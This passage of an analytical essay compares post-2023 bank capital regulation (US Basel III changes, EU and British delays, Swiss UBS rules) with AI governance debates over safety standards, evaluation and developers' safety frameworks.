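| Lower standard risk weights | Smaller banks | −7.8% |

The first two rows imply that the Basel rules alone would raise the largest banks' requirements by about 1.4%, far less than in 2023. *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026) compared this small increase to the one expected in Britain.

A Federal Reserve official told reporters that CET1 requirements would fall by $20 billion to $21 billion, not counting the changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio. Staff told Barr that, with all the changes included, Tier 1 requirements across the banking system would fall by about $117 billion. That is a little less than 6% of banks' Tier 1 capital.

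Staff thought the changes could make bank failures and crises more likely, but only by an "immaterial amount". They thought requirements would probably stay at least as strict as before the pandemic, and they placed the resulting level of capital well within the range that academic studies find optimal. In a June speech, Barr said American standards were already near the low end of that range. Both could be true, because the studies disagree widely about the best level.

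### Departures from the agreement

Barr counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements, and several of them concern trading. Banks had long based capital for trading on "value at risk", a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. Suppose a bank's three worst days out of 100 bring losses of 10, 20 and 90. Value at risk, measured where the worst 3% of days begins, is 10, and would still be 10 if the 90 became 900. The new Basel rules instead use the average loss on the worst days, which is 40 here and would rise to 310 with the larger loss.

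The American proposal adopts that improvement but drops a safeguard against optimistic models. Under the 2017 agreement, an "output floor" keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5% or more of what the standard calculation gives. The American version has no such floor for trading and uses the standard calculation as a cap. If the standard calculation gives 100, a bank whose model gives 60 would have to use 72.5 with the floor, but could use 60 under the American proposal. A bank whose model gives 130 could use 100. (This simplifies the Basel rule, which applies the floor to a bank's total risk-weighted assets and not to trading alone.)

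Bowman answered that the most significant departure from the Basel standard would make the American rules stricter, by no longer letting banks use their own models for credit risk. Federal Reserve staff said the proposal as a whole was still more demanding than the standard. The Basel Committee's peer reviewers, who do not let strictness in one area make up for laxity in another, could still mark the United States down. Bowman said that American participation would be questionable if the Committee demanded "blind adherence".

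Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The board had not announced a vote by 5 December.

### The leverage ratio and the G-SIB surcharge

American regulators had already finished loosening the leverage ratio requirement in November 2025. The old rule took effect in 2018 and required 5% at the eight largest holding companies and 6% at their insured subsidiaries. The new rule follows the 2017 Basel formula of 3% plus half of the bank's surcharge under the international method, but caps the addition at one percentage point for the subsidiaries. The United States had helped persuade other countries to adopt that formula while keeping a stricter rule for its own banks, and the new rule removes most of that difference.

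The case for the change is that a leverage ratio ignores risk, so if it requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule, banks have a reason to avoid safe business. Bowman wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop again. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr objected that the change would also favour the largest banks over community and regional ones.

A lower leverage backstop lets later cuts to the risk-weighted requirement reduce required capital by more. A bank with total exposures of 1,000 and risk-weighted assets of 500 needs Tier 1 capital of 50 if the risk-weighted requirement is 10%. If regulators cut that to 9%, the risk-weighted requirement falls to 45, but a leverage requirement of 5% of total exposures would still hold the bank at 50. A 4% leverage requirement is only 40, so the bank would need 45. Barr calculated that because of the new leverage rule,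 the March proposals would reduce Tier 1 requirements by an extra 0.6 percentage points at the largest holding companies and 2.3 points at their insured subsidiaries.

The proposed surcharge cut rests partly on a reasonable technical point. The American formula multiplies measures of a bank's size and activity by fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises even when it only grows in line with the economy. The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review the coefficients regularly but had not completed a review in more than ten years. The proposal would lower the coefficients once and then adjust them automatically for economic growth.

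Barr accepted the case for updating the formula but called the size of the one-off reduction arbitrary, because it brings scores back in line with the less strict international method. The American formula is meant to measure different things, including a bank's reliance on short-term funding from financial markets, which can disappear in a panic. The proposal would cut that funding's weight from about 30% to the 20% originally intended.

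Barr and the staff also disagreed about whether banks' reliance on short-term funding had grown. Barr said that between 2016 and 2024 such funding had risen from about 30% to 40% of risk-weighted assets, while staff said it had stayed at about 20% of total assets. The figures are compatible. If a bank's short-term funding stays at 20 and its total assets at 100, the first ratio rises from 30% to 40% when risk-weighted assets fall from about 67 to 50. Staff attributed the rise partly to banks buying more low-risk assets since the pandemic. Whether the rise justifies more capital depends on whether the danger of a run increases with how risky a bank's assets are or only with how much short-term debt it has.

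### Britain and the EU wait for the United States

While Washington rewrote its proposal, European officials repeatedly changed their own timetables.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EU moves trading rules to January 2026 | Align with other major jurisdictions |
| September 2024 | Britain moves whole package to January 2026 | Consultation responses and other countries' timetables |
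| January 2025 | Britain moves whole package to January 2027 | Uncertainty about the United States; competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | EU moves trading rules to January 2027 | Further delays elsewhere |
| January 2026 | Britain confirms January 2028 for trading models | Uncertainty about other countries' timing |
| June 2026 | EU offsets the effect of the trading rules for three years from January 2027 | Major jurisdictions expected to delay by at least another year |

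These statements are the most direct evidence that governments responded to one another. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said its January 2025 delay would allow time for American plans to become clearer. It still kept January 2030 as the date for full application by shortening the period banks have to adjust. In July 2025 it proposed the further delay for banks' trading models. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consultation Basel 3.1 adjustments to the market risk framework* (2025) reports this alongside the EU's postponement a month earlier.

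The EU was even more explicit about competition. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025), Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom". The same statement announced the proposed one-year delay to the trading rules as a way to keep EU banks competitive. Mondo Visione reported that the European Banking Authority had estimated the rules would raise capital requirements for market risk by about 30% on average and by up to roughly 80% at some banks. Most banks' total requirements would rise far less, because they need much more capital for loans than for trading.

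By June 2026 the European Commission had used up its legal power to postpone the rules. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains that it turned to a multiplier, which reduces the new capital requirement for banks that would otherwise need more capital. For instance, if the rules raise a bank's requirement for trading from 100 to 130, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings it back to 100. The European Parliament and member governments had up to six months to object. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years awaiting US standards* reports that the aim was to protect European banks until it was clear what both the United States and Britain would do. Britain was also waiting for clarity about other countries.

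If officials meant what they said, the delay differed somewhat from the race that Dell'Ariccia and Marquez describe, in which each country gains by being lax even when the other is strict. Suppose instead that each of two governments gets 4 if both apply the rules, 3 if it waits, and 1 if it applies them alone. Each would then apply the rules if it expected the other to, and wait otherwise. An agreed date that both believed in would be enough to end the delay.

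The delay may also have a reason less related to competition. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that the PRA worried about the operational burden and complexity of moving first. A bank that trades in London and New York would have to run two systems for a time, and might then have to change the British one. It would face this burden even if no customer ever moved to an American bank.

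But the EU has also begun planning changes of its own. In May 2026, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would start work later that year on new trading rules, to ensure a level playing field with the United States. (FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the official name of the trading rules.) The American rejection of the output floor left the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). Barr had predicted in March that other jurisdictions would want to follow. By October the French regulator wanted permanent changes to the EU's floor, but Finnish and Dutch supervisors resisted, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*.

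The outcome was still open in December. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop one form of relief, while banks were asking for another that would recognise the benefits of diversifying across asset types.

### Competitiveness as a regulator's duty

The law requires some regulators to consider competitiveness. Parliament removed such a duty in Britain after the financial crisis, but in 2023 it gave the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) a secondary objective to support the country's international competitiveness and growth. The PRA's main objective is still the safety of banks, and the secondary one applies only as far as it is consistent with international standards.

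The new objective did not formally apply to the final Basel rules. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) explains that transitional regulations exempted them, although the PRA still had to "have regard" to competitiveness and growth and gave both strong consideration. It also adjusted some of the international standards partly to support British competitiveness, for example by using more finely graded risk weights for companies without a credit rating. Political pressure probably mattered more than the wording of the law. According to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*, the Labour government had been pressing regulators to do more for growth. Earlier in the month of the delay, Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, had warned against joining a "race to the bottom".

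EU law let the Commission delay or temporarily amend the trading rules, and the Commission used that power to keep European banks competitive abroad. In November 2026, the European Banking Authority, which advises on the rules, was also looking for ways to make capital rules competitive (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

Supporters of such duties argue that a regulator that answers only for safety has no reason to consider lost credit or growth. The two-country formula from the discussion of economic models, where each regulator chose 6%, shows the danger. If both governments tell their regulators to care more about lost business, raising its weight from 3 to 4, each chooses 5%. Neither country gains business, because the other has done the same, and both are less safe. A duty to promote growth at home need not have this effect, since a regulator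 could follow it by cutting a wasteful rule even if no foreign bank would take the business.

### Cryptoassets

The United States and Britain also declined to apply the Basel standard on cryptoassets as written. The Committee published it in December 2022 and wanted it to take effect in January 2026. The standard gives Bitcoin and similar assets a risk weight of up to 1,250%. At the maximum weight, a bank needs $100 of capital for every $100 of the asset, because the minimum total capital ratio is 8%. Stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can receive the same treatment if they run on open networks that no company controls.

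In November 2025 the Committee decided to speed up a review of parts of the standard. The United States and Britain had put pressure on it to reconsider the strict standard by refusing to adopt it. In 1987 an agreement between the same two countries had pushed the rest of the Committee towards a common capital rule.

The refusal is weak evidence of a race. Both governments wanted to attract the industry, and the Trump administration openly promoted it. But Congress passed a law regulating stablecoins in July 2025, after the Committee had written its standard, so it was reasonable to argue that the standard's treatment of stablecoins was out of date.

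### The countries that went ahead

More than 80% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions have put the new rules for credit and operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and failed systems) into force without waiting for the United States. Not all of these decisions were independent, because the EU and eight of its countries are separate members but share one law. Still, the EU has applied the rules since January 2025, and Switzerland and Japan have also adopted the final standards. If every country had to match the laxest of its main rivals, none of this would have happened while the United States applied older rules.

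Canada adopted the standards early but did not fully implement them. In February 2025, its regulator froze the output floor at 67.5% instead of raising it to 72.5%, while it watched what other countries did.

Switzerland went furthest in the other direction. The merger with Credit Suisse left UBS with assets of roughly twice Swiss GDP, and in June 2025 the government proposed that the parent company fully back its foreign subsidiaries with common equity. The government estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion more. The change would address a weakness that had hurt Credit Suisse, which was that losses in the value of foreign subsidiaries reduced the parent's capital. Suppose a parent has equity of 100 and has put 60 of it into a foreign subsidiary. If the subsidiary loses half its value, the parent's equity falls to 70, just when it may need capital at home. Under the proposal, the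 parent could not count the 60, so its regulatory capital would be 40 both before and after the loss.

UBS said the requirement would put it at a disadvantage against foreign banks, and newspapers reported that it was considering moving its headquarters abroad. As with Nordea, it is hard to know how seriously to take such reports. The proposal needed parliament's approval, and the government did not expect it to take effect before 2028. In December 2025, lawmakers from several parties suggested a compromise that would let UBS meet up to half of the requirement with contingent convertible bonds, the kind of debt that had absorbed Credit Suisse's losses too late to save the bank.

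Switzerland's proposal fits the shock explanation for strict rules better than it fits a race to the top. The government had just rescued a bank, and Swiss taxpayers would be liable if UBS failed. Concern about foreign competition seems to have strengthened opposition to the proposal and may yet lead to weaker rules.

### Why standards loosened

Barr fears that American departures from the agreement will start a race to the bottom, and Esho and Hernández de Cos have similarly warned against weakening the common standards. Their best evidence comes from Europe. The EU applied the credit rules even though the United States had not, but it delayed the rules on trading, where a large customer can most easily move its business to a foreign bank. Britain likewise postponed its rules on trading models for longer than the rest of its package, and the PRA cited the cross-border nature of some trading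 as a reason to align with other countries. We would expect this pattern if governments yielded to competitive pressure only where they feared losing business.

However, officials' stated reasons are not proof that foreign competition drove their decisions. France had wanted weaker capital rules since 2010, long before it could cite an American delay, and foreign competition is a convenient argument for a government that already wants to help its banks.

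Bowman and other American officials describe the changes as simplification and better measurement of risk. Some details support that description. The largest banks would calculate one set of risk-weighted ratios instead of two, and regulators would stop counting some trading and operational risks in both the Basel rules and the stress test. After a five-year transition, all banks with more than $100 billion in assets would also have to count unrealised losses on certain securities in calculating capital. Silicon Valley Bank had been able to ignore such losses. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the new framework, while *Courting Crisis*, which Kress wrote with the Money and Banking bloggers, argues that it would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

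Other details are harder to justify as better measurement. The standard risk weight for business loans would fall from 100% to 95%, and the weight for assets without a category of their own from 100% to 90%. These changes would lower requirements without distinguishing safe assets from risky ones. Barr also noted that the rules for smaller banks include many of the lower risk weights from the large-bank proposal but few of the higher ones. In *Comptroller Gould Statement on Notice of Proposed Rulemakings* (2026), Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, described the aim differently, as "resetting the risk tolerance for the banking system". A government may reasonably choose to accept more risk, but that goes beyond removing duplication.

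Domestic politics explains the American changes best. The estimated effect of the Basel rules fell from 16% to about 1.4% after a change of president and of vice chair, while the international agreement stayed the same. Nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee had written to regulators asking for rules that did not restrict credit unnecessarily, according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025). The largest percentage cut would go to banks with less than $100 billion in assets, which have few foreign rivals. If fear of foreign banks had driven the package, one would expect the largest cut to go to the G-SIBs.

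Foreign competition played some part. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reported that large American banks complained of a competitive disadvantage and that policymakers were receptive. Fading memories of the crisis may also have made the cuts easier. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, introduced the March proposals by noting that almost two decades had passed since the crisis.

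American officials talked more about rivals at home, the non-bank lenders that now dominate mortgage lending. Bowman and Christopher Waller, another governor, wanted to reduce the disincentives that had driven mortgage business out of banks. Loosening a bank rule to win business back from less regulated lenders is a domestic race to the bottom, although it could reduce overall risk if banks make the loans more safely than non-banks do.

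Domestic politics in one country can also create competitive pressure in others. The United States changed course mainly for domestic reasons, and its delay then gave European governments a competitive reason to postpone or soften their rules on bank trading. A final American vote would help show how strong that pressure is, because Britain and the EU could no longer cite uncertainty about the American rules. Permanent relief for European banks after that would be much stronger evidence of a race to the bottom than another delay.

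## How the banking case entered the debate on AI

On 26 May 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay people to study how other industries had set standards for safety and welfare. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (Karnofsky 2023), he hoped that AI companies would voluntarily adopt a published safety standard and that governments might later write it into law. A company might sign up early in the hope that its competitors would follow, because it would then give up less business for safety. Karnofsky thought financial regulation was promising to study because financial risks are hard to assess and the rules go beyond simple checklists. He also wanted to hear about failures, such as the credit ratings that misled investors before 2008.

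The call led to several dozen case studies, at least two of them about banking. By default, Karnofsky funded up to 50 hours of work on each. Nathan Barnard, an aspiring researcher in AI governance, wrote about stress tests and concluded that a demanding standard can spread even when countries compete and do not coordinate. The other study covered the Basel Accords and emphasised that they had taken years to negotiate. Governments could regulate AI well without first reaching an international agreement if Barnard's case is the better guide, but if the Basel study is, they need an agreement and can't expect one soon.

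### Barnard's argument from stress tests

Barnard started from the premise that banks exploit weaker rules. He relied mainly on Houston, Lin and Ma's finding that banks sent more money to countries with fewer rules, and described the effect as meaningful but not overwhelmingly large. He warned that cause and effect are hard to separate, because banks may also lobby harder for soft rules in countries where they already do business.

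If banks behave this way, regulators have a reason to undercut one another. Stress tests are costly for banks, so a country with lenient tests would gain business, and because a large crisis spreads across borders, other countries would bear part of the damage. Barnard compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both regulators end up lax although each would prefer both to be strict.

Yet stress tests spread to every major jurisdiction, including China. Barnard thought they had become stricter over time, for instance when the ECB added liquidity tests. He found no explicit coordination between central banks, and added on Aaron's podcast that the Federal Reserve had played no part in making the others adopt the tests.

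Barnard concluded that a race to the bottom is not inevitable, even where firms exploit differences in rules and no treaty restrains governments. He called this "actually quite encouraging" for AI regulation, though he did not want to overstate the analogy.

He gave most weight to the visible success of the American test in 2009, which other central banks wanted to repeat. He also suspected that central bankers' culture mattered. He had found no discussion of regulatory arbitrage in their writing on stress tests, and inferred that they did not see competing for banks as part of their job. He guessed, too, that too little business moves between countries for any of them to lose much by having strict rules.

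Barnard also considered whether large banks welcome the tests because they keep out smaller competitors, but thought it unlikely. Large American banks had spent decades lobbying for less regulation, which they would probably not have done if strict rules helped them. But a bank can oppose most rules and still benefit from one of them, so the lobbying doesn't rule out this possibility.

### Secret tests, independence and crises

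Barnard also concluded from the banking case that people who test AI models should keep the details of their tests from developers. He contrasted the rating agencies, whose models banks had roughly known, with the Federal Reserve, whose secrecy he thought had prevented most gaming of its stress tests. The Federal Reserve has now decided to publish its models, so secrecy is no longer the accepted practice he took it to be. The case for secrecy may still be stronger in AI than in banking, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, while a bank has to change its lending to game a stress test. The main legal argument for openness, that a secret model had become a binding rule, also applies only where a test has legal consequences.

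Barnard thought that private standards often become law. Banks were using stress tests in the 1990s, long before supervisors required them, and in 1975 American regulators wrote the ratings of a few private agencies into their rules. He attributed this to "regulatory laziness" more than to lobbying, since using existing ratings saved officials work. He told Aaron that the evaluations of ARC Evals, the AI testing group now called METR, could plausibly become law in the same way. The precedent is mixed, because the agencies whose ratings became law later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

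Barnard argued that the best stress tests were rigorous because the central banks that ran them were independent. He contrasted the Federal Reserve with OFHEO, which let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pass, and the ECB with the European bodies that ran the weaker tests before 2014. He thought an American AI regulator would ideally be built like the Federal Reserve. He doubted that this was feasible, which he saw as a small argument for giving the US military a larger role, because career professionals run it too. But the Federal Reserve's change of course on capital since 2025 suggests that independence has limits.

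His most pessimistic lesson was that good financial regulation had tended to come only after a crisis. He told Aaron he would be "a bit more scared and even quite a lot more scared" in a world without "warning shots", meaning serious accidents that humanity survives and learns from. This lesson also qualifies his encouraging conclusion, since stress tests spread only after a crisis had shown governments why they needed them.

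### What the Basel Accords study found

The Basel study, which took about six weeks, examined how a committee without legal powers came to write rules that more than 100 countries use, at least in part. It attributed this mainly to consensus. The Basel Committee consults widely for years before it publishes a standard, so its members have largely accepted the rules by the time they appear. The members also agreed on what they wanted to prevent, because everyone knew what a banking crisis looked like. The study described earlier failures as pivotal in creating that agreement.

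Power mattered too, especially American pressure for Basel I. Agreement was also easier because the Group of Ten was small but accounted for most of the world's banking capital. The study treats both consensus and power as causes without ranking them, though the order of events in 1987 suggests that power mattered more.

According to the study, the accords worked partly because they suited banks' commercial interests, but regulators had also shaped those interests. Banks widely felt that markets expected them to comply. Resistance came mostly from governments worried about their economies or their sovereignty.

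The author was unenthusiastic about trying to write Basel-style rules for AI in the near term because there was too little agreement about the problem. They also warned against relying on such standards to slow AI development, because consensus takes so long. The Basel Committee took 13 years to agree on its first capital requirement. At that pace, a body that started in 2023 would agree on its first standard in 2036.

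The author also expected an AI version to do less well than the original unless many non-catastrophic early warnings came first. A consensus among governments and companies would also not bind malicious users of AI. The author still thought voluntary standards would be useful, mainly for building the staff, agenda and institutions that later rules would need. The Basel Committee's first 13 years support that advice, although the committee had the backing of central banks from the start.

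### Finance as a model for international agreement

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, told the Financial Times (2024) that governments should apply the "really remarkable" cooperation on financial regulation to AI. He led the Committee from 2019 to 2024 and now runs the BIS, according to its *Biographical note* (2026). He thought governments were less likely to find the right solution without a coordinated response. But in the remarks that Prakash (2024) quotes in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, he said only that others could perhaps use the experience "to a certain extent".

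His explanation of why finance had done better is not very encouraging for AI. According to Crónica Económica, he suggested that financial regulators had started earlier, in the 1970s, and had built trust by keeping their commitments. AI regulators have had only a few years to do so. He also observed that geopolitics was making common agreements harder to reach. That has since proved true in banking, where the United States has still not adopted the final Basel rules.

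INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* called in 2023 for global cooperation to prevent "jurisdictional arbitrage" in AI. But it also warned that strict rules could cause AI companies to fall behind, just as EU rules had arguably made European banks less profitable than American ones. Swedish banks do not fit this argument well, because they were very profitable under some of the strictest capital requirements in the EU.

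The legal scholar Philipp Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, argued in July 2026 that coordination would be harder in digital regulation than it had been in finance. After 2008, financial supervisors could converge on stability as a shared goal. Governments that regulate digital companies disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical harmonisation can't settle such disagreements. Paech would have them make binding commitments only where their interests align, and set conditions for foreign firms that want access to their markets. (New York and London had a similar source of leverage over foreign banks in 1987.)

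Finance had less of a shared goal than this contrast suggests. Germany and France tried to protect their banks and the firms that borrowed from them during the Basel III negotiations. Paech was also writing about the whole digital economy, including social media. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, the longer study by Paech and Cohen behind the argument, has the same wide scope. Governments that disagree about free expression might still agree that they don't want AI to help terrorists make biological weapons. An agreement limited to dangers of that kind would be closer to the clearly defined problem that the Basel study stressed.

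### Borrowing the tools

Other writers want to borrow the tools of bank supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they have released. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists with emergency plans ready.

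The system would also require "buffers", which in this case are safeguards such as network isolation, independent audits and limits on the speed of deployment. Riskier models would need larger buffers, as riskier assets need more capital. Mehta measures how much damage a model could do by multiplying three numbers:

training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with compute of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40.

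A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only query the model count as 200. If the same testers could examine its internals, 300 hours would count in full. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

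Mehta expects developers to game these measures, as banks gamed risk weights. If the developer in the example argued its autonomy score down from 0.8 to 0.6, the total would fall from 40 to 30 without any change to the model. The proposed remedies, which resemble Basel's, include standard tables for assigning scores, publication of both the developer's own figure and the standard one, and outside audits.

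A less obvious problem is that the scales are relative to the industry. If every model became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would not change, so this part of the formula would miss the industry-wide build-up that Mehta most wants to detect. Other parts of the system might detect it, since Mehta would also track tests of dangerous capabilities and the rate of improvement on standard tasks.

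Mehta acknowledges that the analogy has limits. An auditor can't check a model's capability against a balance sheet, and AI can change a great deal within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. Ratios borrowed from banking could therefore give false assurance. Mehta proposes treating them as rough measurements and testing them in exercises before relying on them.

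A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed something closer to a literal capital requirement. Developers would hold reserves against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An illustrative scale sets the reserve at 1% to 3% of revenue for a narrow model whose outputs are mostly verifiable, and at 20% to 35% or more for a powerful model whose reasoning nobody can verify. The former trader hopes that investors would then value developers with safer models more highly.

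One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose financial risks, while people who worry about misalignment fear extinction. The trader agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but thought financial penalties were probably the only ones policymakers could impose. A reserve could give a developer something to lose, but it could not absorb an irreversible loss as bank capital absorbs bad loans. The reserve also depends on revenue, so a developer would not need one for a dangerous model that earned nothing because it was used only internally, which is the kind of model Mehta wants to cover.

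### Three claims about banking and AI

These writers use banking to support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition can raise standards, or at least need not lower them | Barnard (the weaker version) | Competitors had a strong reason to undercut but did not; for the stronger version, they also tightened in response to one another |
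| An international minimum can stop undercutting | Hernández de Cos, INSEAD Knowledge, Mehta | Members are stricter than they would be without it, and do not simply compete over whatever it leaves out |
| Particular tools transfer | Mehta, the former trader, Barnard on secret tests | Outsiders can check the measure, it tracks the danger, and developers cannot easily game it |

Barnard argues only that competition need not lower standards, while some AI developers have gone further and talked of starting a race to the top. Evidence that an agreement worked supports neither claim. The claim about an international minimum needs evidence from times when countries had something to lose by keeping to it, such as the years since 2023. The record for those years is mixed. Most members of the Basel Committee applied the final rules on credit, but the EU and Britain put off some of the rules on trading.

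Whether a tool from bank regulation would work for AI is largely separate from whether governments compete to loosen their rules. A well-designed secret test could reveal a dangerous model even if governments were undercutting one another. But governments must also be willing to use the test, so Mehta's proposal depends on an agreement between them. Mehta thinks a common baseline in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter developers from moving to lenient countries.

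### Testing Barnard's inference

Barnard's narrowest conclusion, that a race to the bottom is not inevitable, is sound because one counterexample is enough to prove it. His premise that central banks did not coordinate is too strong, but outside the EU they coordinated more on the methods of stress tests than on their severity, so countries could still undercut one another. He also finds the case encouraging for AI, but this assumes that the tests withstood serious competitive pressure and that AI rules could do the same.

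His own explanations make that doubtful. If too little business moves between countries for strict rules to be costly, regulators had little reason to undercut one another. Stress tests would then show that standards can survive weak competition, but not whether they would survive the stronger competition that people fear in AI.

The success of the 2009 test raises a similar problem. Suppose that during a panic, a country gains 5 from a tough public test because it restores confidence in the country's banks, and loses 2 in business to foreign banks. The country comes out 3 ahead whatever other countries do, so it faces no prisoner's dilemma. If the gain in confidence falls to 1 after the panic, the country would be better off with an easier test, even though foreign competition is no stronger. The spread of stress tests after 2009 may therefore be better evidence that they were valuable in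 a crisis than that competition is harmless.

Barnard also did not separate imitation from competition, although his main explanation is a case of imitation. Comparing countries whose banks faced much foreign competition with those whose banks faced little could tell the two apart. If the exposed countries adopted tougher tests, and did so after their rivals had, that would suggest a race to the top. If they adopted weaker tests, competition was probably holding standards down. If exposure made no difference, imitation would be the better explanation.

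The difference matters for AI because governments need to see a success before they can imitate it, as with the American bank stress test of 2009. When a safeguard prevents an AI disaster, there may be no visible success, so governments would find it harder to know what to copy.

Barnard also studied only stress tests, and could have reached a different conclusion by studying another instrument, such as the EU's delayed rules on bank trading. Even among stress tests, the term "adopted" includes both the ECB's demanding 2014 test and the one that Dexia passed.

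The evidence that the tests "hardened" has weakened since Barnard wrote in 2023. Some loosening had already happened by then, and he notes that one of the annual American tests had come to cover only much larger banks than at first. He also took the rescue of Credit Suisse as a sign that the reforms had worked, because it had needed no public bailout, but it relied on large guarantees from the Swiss state. Model changes made the 2026 American test milder, and after banks passed it comfortably that June, Vigna (2026) wondered in *Stress testing the stress tests* whether the tests were stressful enough. The pressure on the Federal Reserve was mainly domestic, so standards can soften even when countries are not competing to loosen them.

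Barnard's point about culture has held up in part. Ingves in Sweden, Woods in Britain and Barr in the United States have all warned against a race to the bottom, which suggests that some senior supervisors don't want to compete for banks by being lenient. But governments can change what they ask of supervisors, as Parliament did when it gave the PRA a competitiveness objective in the year Barnard's study appeared.

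## Competition between AI developers compared with banking

Barnard used stress tests to argue only that competition need not lower standards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the stronger claim that competition can raise standards. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would publish similar policies that might in time become industry standards or laws.

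### How the frameworks spread

OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic thinks its example encouraged both. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Some have also introduced filters like Anthropic's, which block requests for help with biological weapons.

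But other developers may have copied a policy that looked sensible, as central banks did with stress tests. Britain also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, a few days after Google DeepMind published its own. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require something similar, so the latest adopters may simply be obeying the law.

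Publishing a framework is also much easier than holding back a model that doesn't meet it, so the promises to hold such models back are a better test of Anthropic's claim.

### The promise to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version, of February 2026.

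Anthropic gave several reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved harder than expected, governments had been slow to act, and Anthropic would eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations "currently not possible".

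Competition was another reason. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

This is close to a race to the bottom. Anthropic's argument is about losing influence over safety rather than losing customers, but a developer that falls behind would probably lose both. The company also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

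GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered developers' safety commitments worthless.

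Anthropic kept the safeguards that were not too burdensome for it. In May 2025, it had introduced stricter protection against biological and chemical misuse, at what it called reasonable cost. Similarly, governments were most willing to demand capital from banks that already had it.

The pause was only one of many revisions, and most of them tightened some provisions and loosened others.

| Date | Developer | Stricter | Looser |
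|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | New reports on how well safeguards work | Persuasion no longer covered; safeguards may fall if a rival's do |
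| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No promise to pause |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. That may be right, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the change corrected a mistake or was merely convenient for the company. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty when a bank argues for a lower risk weight.

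### Commitments that depend on rivals

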